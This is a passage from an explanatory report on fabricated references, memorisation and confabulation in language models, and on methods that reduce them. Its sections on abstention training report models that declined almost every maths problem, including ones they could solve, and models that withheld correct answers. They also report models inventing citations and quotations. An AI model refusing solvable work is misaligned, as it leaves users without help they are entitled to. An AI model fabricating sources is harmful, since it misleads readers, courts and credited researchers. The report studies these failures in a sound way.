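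The 2025 rate is about 12 times the *Lancet* audit's rate for that year, but the definitions differ. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as fabricated if the closest real work differed from it in at least two important details, such as authors and page numbers. But they checked only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, so they will have missed other fabricated references. They also stopped at the first fabricated reference in each paper, so they can't give a total.

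Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

In computing education the numbers are small but rising. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest conference in their data, they found 3 in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

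### How fabricated references get into print

Few of the affected papers have mostly fabricated references. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the growth came mainly from papers in which no more than 10% of the references were unmatched. In an extreme case from the *Lancet* audit, a paper on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

Topaz began the audit after using an AI chatbot to polish a commentary. The chatbot inserted an invented reference. Topaz checked the citations but missed it, and a journal editor noticed it.

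Fabricated references can appear even when authors don't ask for new sources. Li and Mei (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references, which an ordinary reference manager does by looking the numbers up, and had not checked the result. The commentary listed more than ten references, most of which could not be found in public databases.

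Editors and moderators catch only some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers on arXiv with 30,981 that its moderators had rejected. The rejected papers had a much higher rate of fabricated references, but an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references were in papers the moderators accepted. The team also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

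An invented work can look real once a published paper cites it. Google Scholar creates entries for works listed in papers' references even when it has no other record of them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no publication. Someone who checks a fabricated reference there may find an entry and stop looking.

### Who gets the credit

Fabricated references often name real researchers, especially prolific and highly cited ones. Zhao and colleagues linked the names in unmatched arXiv references to researchers' profiles. The researchers credited in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in real references from the same month and field. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. Well-known names probably appear more often in a model's training data, which would make the model more likely to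 include them in an invented reference.

People named in fabricated references seldom find out. Sarah Richardson, a professor, learned of one only because the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholars whom a manuscript had falsely cited, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

Other references credit people who don't exist. Names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in genuine ones to match any researcher's profile. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic work to apparently fictitious authors.

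### What models produce when asked for references

Direct tests give far higher rates than audits, because no author or editor has removed the bad references. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated and another 64 were real works cited with errors, so 56% were faulty. The paper's abstract says "nearly two-thirds", which doesn't match its counts. The fabrication rate was 6% for depression but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are both less studied. Of the 35 fabricated references, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

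Seifi and Seyfi tested newer models in March 2026 with web search switched off. They asked each model for 100 references on intensive care for brain conditions and told it not to invent any.

| Model, without search | Fabricated | Faulty in any way |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 69% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 73% |

Their prompt asked for papers from 2020 or later, which may have made the task harder. In Naser's larger test, all ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser's software failed to confirm between 11.4% (GPT-5 mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of each model's references. These rates are probably a little high, because 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated turned out to be real on a second check.

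Models fabricate far fewer references when they can search the web. In Shin and colleagues' study, models wrote heart-medicine reviews with web search on, and at most about 0.2% of the references were fabricated. The study used different models and a different subject, so the comparison is rough, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Legal research tools can hallucinate even when they retrieve sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates include false statements about real cases as well as invented cases.

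### Court filings

The most widely used count of court cases involving AI hallucinations comes from legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It was 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

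Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It counts cases rather than citations, and some cases involve misrepresented real decisions or other false material. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

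New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions are found. The database grew by about 1,640 cases after mid-December 2025, but the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390, so many of the additions were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late.

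Charlotin calls the total small, "all things considered". That is reasonable given how many documents courts receive, though nobody knows what share of false citations judges detect. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check a filing, as Avianca's did, while a journal article usually has no such reader.

In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented.

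Most people who file such material are not lawyers, but experienced lawyers can do it too. In a November 2026 case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in the Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search, which would mean that people can pick up invented cases without using a chatbot.

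Fabricated references in company and government reports are harder to count because these reports have no equivalent of a citation database or a judge's ruling. Zhao and colleagues point to news coverage of fake citations in a US government report on children's health, and suspect that such errors are more common outside science. That is plausible, but their audit did not test it.

### Whether AI was responsible

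A citation to a nonexistent work does not prove that the author used AI. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author may copy a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without knowing where it came from. Even if AI invented the reference, someone else may have been using the AI.

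It can be hard to establish where a fabricated citation came from, as a Nebraska murder appeal shows. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a defence lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and could not explain them, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It did not decide where the citations had come from, and did not need to, because lawyers must check their citations however they find them.

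Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a public tracker of AI failures run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case and named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's own rules exclude judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from.

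## How do researchers tell which failure a passage shows?

To tell whether a model copied, reworded or invented a passage, researchers look for its source. They check each sentence for copied words, then look for a text the model may have reworded, then check the claims and references. If they find a source, anyone can compare it with the passage. Otherwise, the model may have invented the sentence, inferred it, or taken it from a text the search missed.

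### The order of tests

Exact matching comes first because its results are the hardest to dispute. Checking claims comes last because it takes the most judgement.

| Test | A positive result shows | It does not show | A negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | An earlier text has the same words | That the model learned them from that text, or that they need credit | Copying with small changes, or from a text outside the collection |
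| Near match | The passage follows an earlier text closely | Which copy or edition the model learned it from | Thorough rewording |
| Search for a reworded source | An earlier text has the same content or method | That the model used it, since two people can have the same idea | A source that the search missed |
| Check of claims and references | The claim is supported, and the cited work exists and contains it | That the idea came from the cited work | A true claim or real work missing from the databases |

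A positive result should not end the check, because one sentence can fail in two ways. Suppose a chatbot writes this paragraph for a review of how biologists count frogs. (The paragraph and its sources are fictional.)

> On still nights in late March, after the ice has left the northern ponds but before the alder buds have opened, between forty and sixty males may call along a single kilometre of shoreline, most of them within two metres of the water's edge. Accurate population estimates are essential for effective conservation. To avoid counting a frog twice, surveyors can place three microphones around the pond, locate each caller from the delays between them, and play a test call from a known spot every ten minutes to correct for changes in temperature. A warm spell in winter can make a count too low, because males that call early have gone quiet by the time the survey starts (Lindqvist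 and Aramayo, 2018).

An exact search finds the sentence about still nights in only one source, a naturalist's memoir. The match is about 60 tokens long, above the usual minimum of 50, so coincidence is very unlikely and the sentence counts as copying. The search also finds the sentence about conservation on hundreds of web pages, but that sentence has only eight words and anyone might write it, so the match is not evidence of copying.

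A near-match search finds nothing more here, but it would have been needed if the chatbot had written "40 to 60 males", because that change would have split the copied sentence into two runs of fewer than 50 tokens each.

A search for reworded sources then finds an engineering thesis that contains the microphone method: "We localised callers by arrival-time differences across a triangular array, recalibrating with a reference broadcast at ten-minute intervals." The two descriptions share hardly any words. Many researchers locate sounds with several microphones, so that alone would prove little. But the test call every ten minutes is unusual, and finding the same combination in both texts makes disguised paraphrase the best explanation.

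The search also finds a 2012 paper that explains how warm winters distort frog counts. The chatbot makes the same point but credits Lindqvist and Aramayo, and no database or journal lists a paper by them. The chatbot's sentence is both uncredited reuse, because it repeats the 2012 paper's idea without citing it, and confabulation, because the reference is fabricated.

Someone auditing references would record only the fabricated one, and someone looking for plagiarism might record only the missing credit. Adding their totals would count the sentence twice. Deleting the fabricated reference would still leave the 2012 paper without credit.

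### Completing text that was removed from training

A long match is good evidence that the model learned the words somewhere, but it may not have learned them from the document the checker found. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting training text and training again. They first trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. In 151,598 cases it produced the next 25 tokens exactly.

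The team deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the team instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure dropped to about 1%.

The researchers then searched the original training data for texts similar to a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete. For every passage, they found near-duplicates that had escaped deletion because of small differences. When the deletion was stricter, a larger share of the passages that the models could still complete were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen them.

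In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-deletion test as one of ten experiments in a single training run, which they combined to save money. They took 1,000 passages that an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model on 210 billion tokens. They also checked that the text added for the other experiments did not contain any of the passages. The retrained model completed 74.4% of the passages word for word.

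The researchers' examples suggest that a model can learn to reproduce a passage from near-copies of it. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. One licence begins "Copyright 2013", and a page from a genealogy site invites readers to find more "Karri relatives". Deleting exact copies would leave licences from other years and pages for other surnames in the data. The year and the surname were also in the 25 tokens that the researchers supplied, so the model had to produce only the standard wording that follows. The larger corpus may have contained more such variants, which could explain why the figure is higher than 40%.

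Both studies counted continuations of only 25 tokens, half the usual length, so ordinary prediction probably explains more of these matches than it would in a standard test. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as present in the training data if the data contains a near-duplicate, because the model was then trained on the content. By that definition, most of the completions in these experiments are probably still memorisation.

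It hardly matters for credit whether the chatbot learned the sentence about still nights from the memoir or from a blog that quoted it, because the naturalist wrote it either way. The source matters more in a lawsuit over whether a developer used a particular copy of a book, because the match alone cannot show which copy the model learned from.

### When a search finds nothing

A search may miss the source of the microphone method because the thesis is in Swedish or the index does not include theses. Someone defending the chatbot may then wrongly conclude that the method is original, while a sceptic may wrongly conclude that the chatbot made it up.

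Even a complete search of the training data can miss the source of a memorized passage. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took short texts, including part of a news article and a blog post, that were too recent for existing models to have seen. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and trained the models on them. With about half of the tokens in each copy replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete one of the original texts word for word. An exact search of the damaged copies would have found no long match.

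The team designed these copies to defeat a search, but some ordinary texts have similar faults. Poor transcriptions misspell words and drop punctuation, and a web page may quote only part of an article.

The kind of content can narrow down the possible explanations. A chatbot cannot have counted frogs itself, so if a search finds no source for "between forty and sixty males", the chatbot either invented the figure or took it from a text the search missed. If no source turns up for a method or a proof, the model could also have worked it out, so a careful checker would list the collections searched and leave the question open.

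### Controls using text the model has not seen

To separate recall from good guessing, researchers repeat a test on text that the model cannot have learned, which they call a negative control.

Books published after a model's training are a common control. Cooper and colleagues' study of Books3 used several, including the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Across about 62,000 passages from that novel, Llama 3.1 70B always gave the correct continuation a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. Ordinary prediction therefore fell far below the usual cut-off of 0.001, which is a trillion times higher.

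In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The checker measures how probable the model finds a passage, then does the same for N comparable passages that it never saw:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The checker claims memorisation only if p is no higher than a limit chosen in advance, such as 1%. Suppose 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the sentence about still nights. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the checker can claim that the model memorised the sentence. With only 50 unseen passages, p could never be lower than 1/51, or about 2%, so no result could meet the 1% limit.

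The limit on false alarms applies to each passage separately, so with a 1% limit, someone who tests 1,000 passages that the model has not memorised should expect about ten false alarms. The model may also have memorised a passage that the test does not flag, because a different prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

This comparison also shows when a prompt gives away the answer. When Cooper and colleagues told the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others, it succeeded equally often with both sets, so its success with the training passages is not evidence that it had memorized them.

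Good controls can be hard to find. Cooper and colleagues note in their paper on beam search that it is often difficult to be certain a text was not in the training data. Even a new book may quote an old one. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so the researchers had to remove those quotations. Sherlock Holmes has no ideal control because there are no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle. The researchers suggest using recent mysteries by other writers and stating that the match is looser.

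A control also has to test the right explanation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the disputed study of fine-tuned models, compared fine-tuning on real books with fine-tuning on synthetic stories. Cooper objects that this changes the fine-tuning texts but not whether the model had already seen the book being tested. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, the study's measure rose from 6.3% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning to 19.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, but the longest copied run was 18 words both times. Better guessing from the detailed prompts could therefore explain much of the increase.

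### Fictional documents

New books are a good control for copied words but a poor one for facts, because a model may guess a fact or learn it from many other sources. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the facts. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make up events, write about each one in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and then write questions about the documents. They tested each question on GPT-4o without the document, and for the multiple-choice tests kept only the questions it could not answer.

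The researchers then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Before this training, the models almost never reproduced the last 50 tokens of a document, but they began to do so as they saw the same documents repeatedly. They still almost never reproduced documents the researchers had held back, even after training on others about the same events in the same styles. This is good evidence that a model needs more than a text's facts and style to reproduce 50 tokens of it exactly.

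Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, the model repeats the exact words. In factual memorisation, it keeps the facts but uses different words, and in stylistic memorisation, it keeps the form but not the facts. Users usually want factual memorisation, which becomes disguised paraphrase only when the content needs credit. A fabricated reference is arguably stylistic memorisation, since it has the form of a citation but refers to no real work.

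The experiments also suggest that verbatim and factual memorisation may arise under different conditions. Training on plain lists of the invented facts improved the models' answers least, and training on the varied documents improved them more. Checking a model for copied text is therefore a poor way to find out which facts it has learned from a source.

A correct answer is also imperfect evidence that a model learned a fact, because some results suggested that the models had partly learned what answers in this fictional world tend to look like. The method also requires control over the training data, so researchers can use it to study how models behave in general but not to trace where a commercial chatbot got a particular sentence.

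### Human-written baselines

Researchers also need to know how often people's own writing would fail the same tests. Barmina and colleagues selected 2,000 everyday English sentences as prompts from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers, but discarded 826 (41%) because the whole sentence already occurred in OLMo 3's training data. Some matches may come from copies of Tatoeba, but others are probably sentences that many people write. An exact match for a short, ordinary sentence is therefore almost no evidence of copying.

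Aerni and colleagues provide a human baseline for copied text, and Zhao and colleagues' pre-ChatGPT data provide one for unmatched references. Disguised paraphrase has no human baseline, because Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts no human-written documents.

### The paper that no system could trace

For one of the 200 generated papers in the PAN 2026 plagiarism competition, no program, including the organisers' baselines, placed any of the supposed sources among its first ten results. Greiner-Petter and colleagues then read the paper. Its abstract was about digital health tools and mental well-being, while its supposed sources included a paper on turning stories into videos and another on computer vision. The small version of DeepSeek-R1 that generated the paper had apparently not used the articles it was supposed to combine.

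The organisers concluded that the paper seemed to be "fully hallucinated". Their inspection suggests only that the paper has no obvious connection to the articles the model received. The model may have drawn on other papers about digital health from its training data. To call the whole paper a confabulation, someone would have to search the digital health literature and check the paper's claims.

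The same problem affects PAN's second, less controlled set of papers. For the main set, the organisers told the models not to invent experiments or numerical results. The prompt for the second set had no such rule and asked for 600 to 800 words on experiments for a new paper. Nobody had run any new experiments, so the model could only reuse published results or make some up.

One baseline looked for numbers that a generated paper shares with possible sources, because models rarely change numbers when they reword a text. With this method, the average reciprocal rank of the first true source fell by 73%, from 0.321 on the main set to 0.087 on the second, compared with a 31% drop for plain word matching. The larger drop is consistent with the model having invented more of the numbers in the second set, but it could also have left the original numbers out. The two sets also differ in other ways,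 so the comparison is rough.

The organisers were unsure whether some of these papers still count as plagiarism, so they kept the second set out of the main ranking. That question is hard to settle for a whole paper. A paper could reword a method from one of its sources and then report made-up results. Its method section would be a disguised paraphrase and its results a confabulation, so a checker who had to choose one label for the paper would leave out one of the two failures.

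Classifying each sentence in one set of outputs as copying, disguised paraphrase or confabulation would show how often these failures overlap, but none of the studies described here does this. PAN's organisers knew which articles each model had received but did not separate reworded sentences from invented ones. Lee and colleagues sorted GPT-2's output by type of plagiarism but did not check whether it was true. The large audits of references recorded citations of works that do not exist but did not look for the real source of the idea in the citing sentence. An open model such as OLMo would suit this kind of study because researchers could search its actual training data for both the words and the ideas before checking the claims.

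## What reduces these failures, and does reducing one worsen another?

Developers can prevent most long verbatim copying, and they can train a model to decline many questions it would otherwise get wrong. Studies have found that some methods against copying make a model much worse at quoting, and that a model trained to decline also withholds some correct answers. Filters and search tools may also lead models to reword sources without credit instead of copying or inventing, but the evidence for this is limited. Preprint servers and courts now penalise fabricated references, but there is little evidence so far that the penalties work.

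### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so developers often begin by removing duplicates. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a web corpus, with and without duplicates. When given no prompt, the model trained without duplicates produced about a tenth as much memorised text as the one trained on the original corpus.

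Many developers delete only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so copies with small differences survive. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented 100-token sequences into public-domain books, trained a small model on the books and checked how well a membership test could recognise the sequences. The test's AUROC was 0.59 after one copy and 0.90 after ten identical copies. It was still 0.87 when the copies differed from the original by four tokens. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences they found in The Pile, a widely used corpus, had at least one near-copy of this kind. This fits the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a new model could still complete many of the passages after exact copies were deleted.

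More training on other text is a weak substitute, since Barmina and colleagues found that it reduced copying only modestly.

### Leaving tokens out of the training objective

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced goldfish loss, which changes how a model is trained. Training normally adjusts the model's weights to make every next token more probable, but goldfish loss skips this adjustment for some tokens. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original.

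Suppose a model has memorised a 500-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999. It then has a 61% chance of reciting the whole passage. If training skipped 2% of the tokens and the model has only an even chance of guessing each of those ten, the probability drops to:

0.999⁴⁹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006

The software calculates which tokens to skip from the tokens just before them, so it skips the same tokens in every identical copy of a passage. If it skipped tokens at random, the model could learn from one copy what was skipped in another.

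*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared normal training with Goldfish loss on books repeated in the training data. The score was the length of the longest common subsequence of the output and the true text, divided by the length of the true text. After 128 exposures, a normally trained model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Skipping 2% of the tokens did not worsen their results on general tests.

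The largest test used Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe adding books from Project Gutenberg to the training data between 1 and 128 times. Given 500 tokens of a book, the 70B model scored 0.188 on the next 500 tokens for books that appeared 128 times in training and 0.178 for books that never appeared. Greedy decoding often made the model repeat itself, which could have hidden memorisation, but the score was just as low when the team sampled more varied text.

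This test favoured the method because the added copies were identical. Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many versions of these texts with different line breaks. A single extra token can change which tokens the method leaves out, so a model can learn from one version what was left out of another. Like removing duplicates, goldfish loss works less well when copies differ slightly, and it is weakest on famous texts, which models copy most.

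Goldfish loss also can't undo earlier memorisation. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it while training existing models further on Wikipedia. Exact copying fell to about the level for unseen pages, but in the 405B model it rose slightly as training went on, probably because that model had already learned the tokens the loss skips.

### Training a model to reword

Developers can also train a finished model to avoid memorised wording. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave a model the openings of a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely. They had a larger model paraphrase each one, then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

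The first two columns of the table give the share of test passages that the model largely reproduced. The third gives the share of 11-word sequences in its creative writing that also occur in a public corpus, and the last gives how often it could recite a poem or the opening of a book on request. "Unlearning" means training a model to forget particular texts, here a set of books. Tulu 3 is a chatbot built on Llama.

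| Model | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama after unlearning books | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama after ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Tulu after ParaPO, told not to copy | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Tulu after ParaPO, told it may copy | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

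Unlearning reduced copying only from the books it targeted. ParaPO reduced copying everywhere, but it left Llama almost unable to quote. Llama's score on a test of general knowledge fell much less, from 64.0 to 61.2.

The last two rows show a way to avoid this. The team trained Tulu with an instruction that either allowed or forbade copying, and when copying was allowed, it could quote almost as well as before. But this also shows that the model still has the text memorized. Liu and colleagues restored other models' recall of books with further training, and the same might work on Tulu.

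### Filters on the output

A filter can block copied text without changing the model. The simplest kind stops the model from completing any long sequence that occurs in a protected collection. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match. They found that memorised content still came out in slightly altered form, since changing a few words avoids an exact match, as in the frog example. Users could get this content by asking for a small change of style, and sometimes the original prompt alone was enough.

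Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, combined a filter with rewriting. Their system, BloomScrub, works as follows:

1. Search the draft answer for runs of characters from the protected texts. The index can raise false alarms but never misses a run of 25 characters or more.
2. If any run is longer than a chosen limit, give the copied runs to a model and tell it to rewrite them.
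3. Check the new version, and repeat if necessary.
4. If a long run remains after several attempts, refuse to answer.

On news articles, the longest run copied from the true continuation fell from 542 characters to 54. Telling the model not to copy made no difference to this length. Accuracy on questions about the articles hardly changed (47.9% before and 47.8% after). On a second set of articles, a five-point rating for avoiding invented content fell from 2.9 to 2.5, so rewriting may introduce a few errors. The unfiltered model may also have scored higher because reciting an article reproduces its facts.

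Another approach changes each word as the model writes it. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combined a strong model that may have memorised protected text with a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The probability of each possible next token becomes:

p = (p_safe)ʷ × (p_strong)¹⁻ʷ / Z

Z scales the results so that they add up to 1. The software sets the weight w to keep the output within a fixed distance of the safe model, so w is higher where the two models' predictions differ more, as they do when the strong model starts to recite. For example, the strong model might give the next word of a novel a probability of 0.99 and the safe model might give it 0.1, with only one other word possible. With w at 0.5, the combined probability is about 0.77. Over 50 such words, the chance of reciting the passage falls from about 61% to two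 in a million.

The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong and safe models, while remaining nearly as fluent and factually accurate as the strong model. It also has a mathematical guarantee, but *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) points out that the permitted distance from the safe model grows with every token. For a long enough answer, the guarantee no longer rules out copying.

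### Training a model to decline

The best-tested way to reduce confabulation is to reward a model more for saying "I don't know" than for answering wrongly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Models rewarded only for correct answers almost never declined (second and fifth rows of the table). The table's figures are averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of factual questions.

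| Training | Documents supplied? | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Rewards only correct answers | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Rewards only correct answers | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with rewarding only correct answers, TruthRL reduced correct answers by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 42.8 points without documents. With documents, the reductions were 7.8 and 28.9 points. If declining to answer counts as zero, TruthRL is the better choice in both settings whenever a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

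Learning when to decline explains only part of the gain. A model can reduce its errors by answering less, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at the same rate of answering. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, so about one in six of the withheld answers would have been right. Filtering the original model's answers by semantic entropy did just as well, with 84.6% of the withheld answers wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from learning to answer better.

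The team therefore trained a model only for accuracy and used a probe to withhold its doubtful answers. When this system and TruthRL answered equally often, its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Users can also adjust how cautious it is by changing a threshold, whereas a model trained to decline has a level of caution fixed by training.

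A third option is to check answers against retrieved documents during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that this raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 22.3% to 40.2% on one test, counting only the questions it attempted. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

Newer commercial models can combine a low error rate with substantial knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that, on the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model answered at least 45% of all the questions correctly, so it got at most about 2.3% of them wrong.

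### Why the size of the penalty matters

Kalai and colleagues proposed larger penalties for wrong answers where mistakes are costly. As a training reward, this can fail badly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, of which it initially got 70.1% of its answers right. At that accuracy, answering and declining score equally when the penalty for an error is:

0.701 / (1 − 0.701) = 2.34

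With a penalty four times as large, the model declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight earlier attempts. With a penalty only 25% above the break-even point, it kept answering 94% of them, because training raised its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile. The model did not learn in either case to answer the problems it could solve and decline the rest.

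*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with TruthRL's rewards. Once every sampled response to a question is "I don't know", they all score the same, so the model can't learn from them. The best reward also varies between models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), giving 0.3 points for declining made one small model decline every medical exam question. Another declined 41.0% and got 10.3% wrong, leaving about 49% correct. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reduced needless refusals by adding a penalty for declining questions that have an answer.

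Ideally a user could state how sure the model must be before it answers, but results so far are mixed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its models made fewer errors on mathematics problems as the required confidence rose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that another method, which put the required confidence in the prompt, failed to teach models to change their behavior when it changed.

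### Search tools and checked quotations

Web search helps most when a model uses what it finds. The HalluHard test turns each of 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming into a three-turn conversation. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on this test from about 60% to about 30%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate with search was 38.2%. Both models have since been replaced, but Claude was tested on the same questions with and without search.

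In the table above, the untrained Llama model's error rate rose slightly when it was given documents, because it got more answers right but also declined less often. Documents can therefore increase both how often a model answers and how often it is right. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 7B's error rate fell from 61.4% to 46.5% with documents.

Quotations are easier to check than claims because software can search the cited page for the exact words. This check would have caught all three of Perplexity's faulty quotes about the Birmingham refuse strike. It would have missed ChatGPT's mistake about Zelensky, which was to attribute real words to the wrong speaker. The check is promising, but without a controlled test it is hard to say how much it would lower error rates in news answers.

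### Finding sources before claiming novelty

Tracing tools can help restore missing credit, but only when the output keeps the source's wording. OLMoTrace would not connect the microphone method in the frog example to the thesis it came from.

To catch reworded ideas, a developer could require a literature search before a system describes its result as new. The evidence for this is indirect. ClaimNov, the novelty check that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested, was good at recognising whole papers that had been reworked but poor at tracing a single borrowed idea. A required search would therefore probably catch reworked papers more often than borrowed steps in a proof. Some omissions would still be easy to catch, such as the 2016 paper missing from OpenAI's sphere packing result.

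### Side effects that remain conjecture

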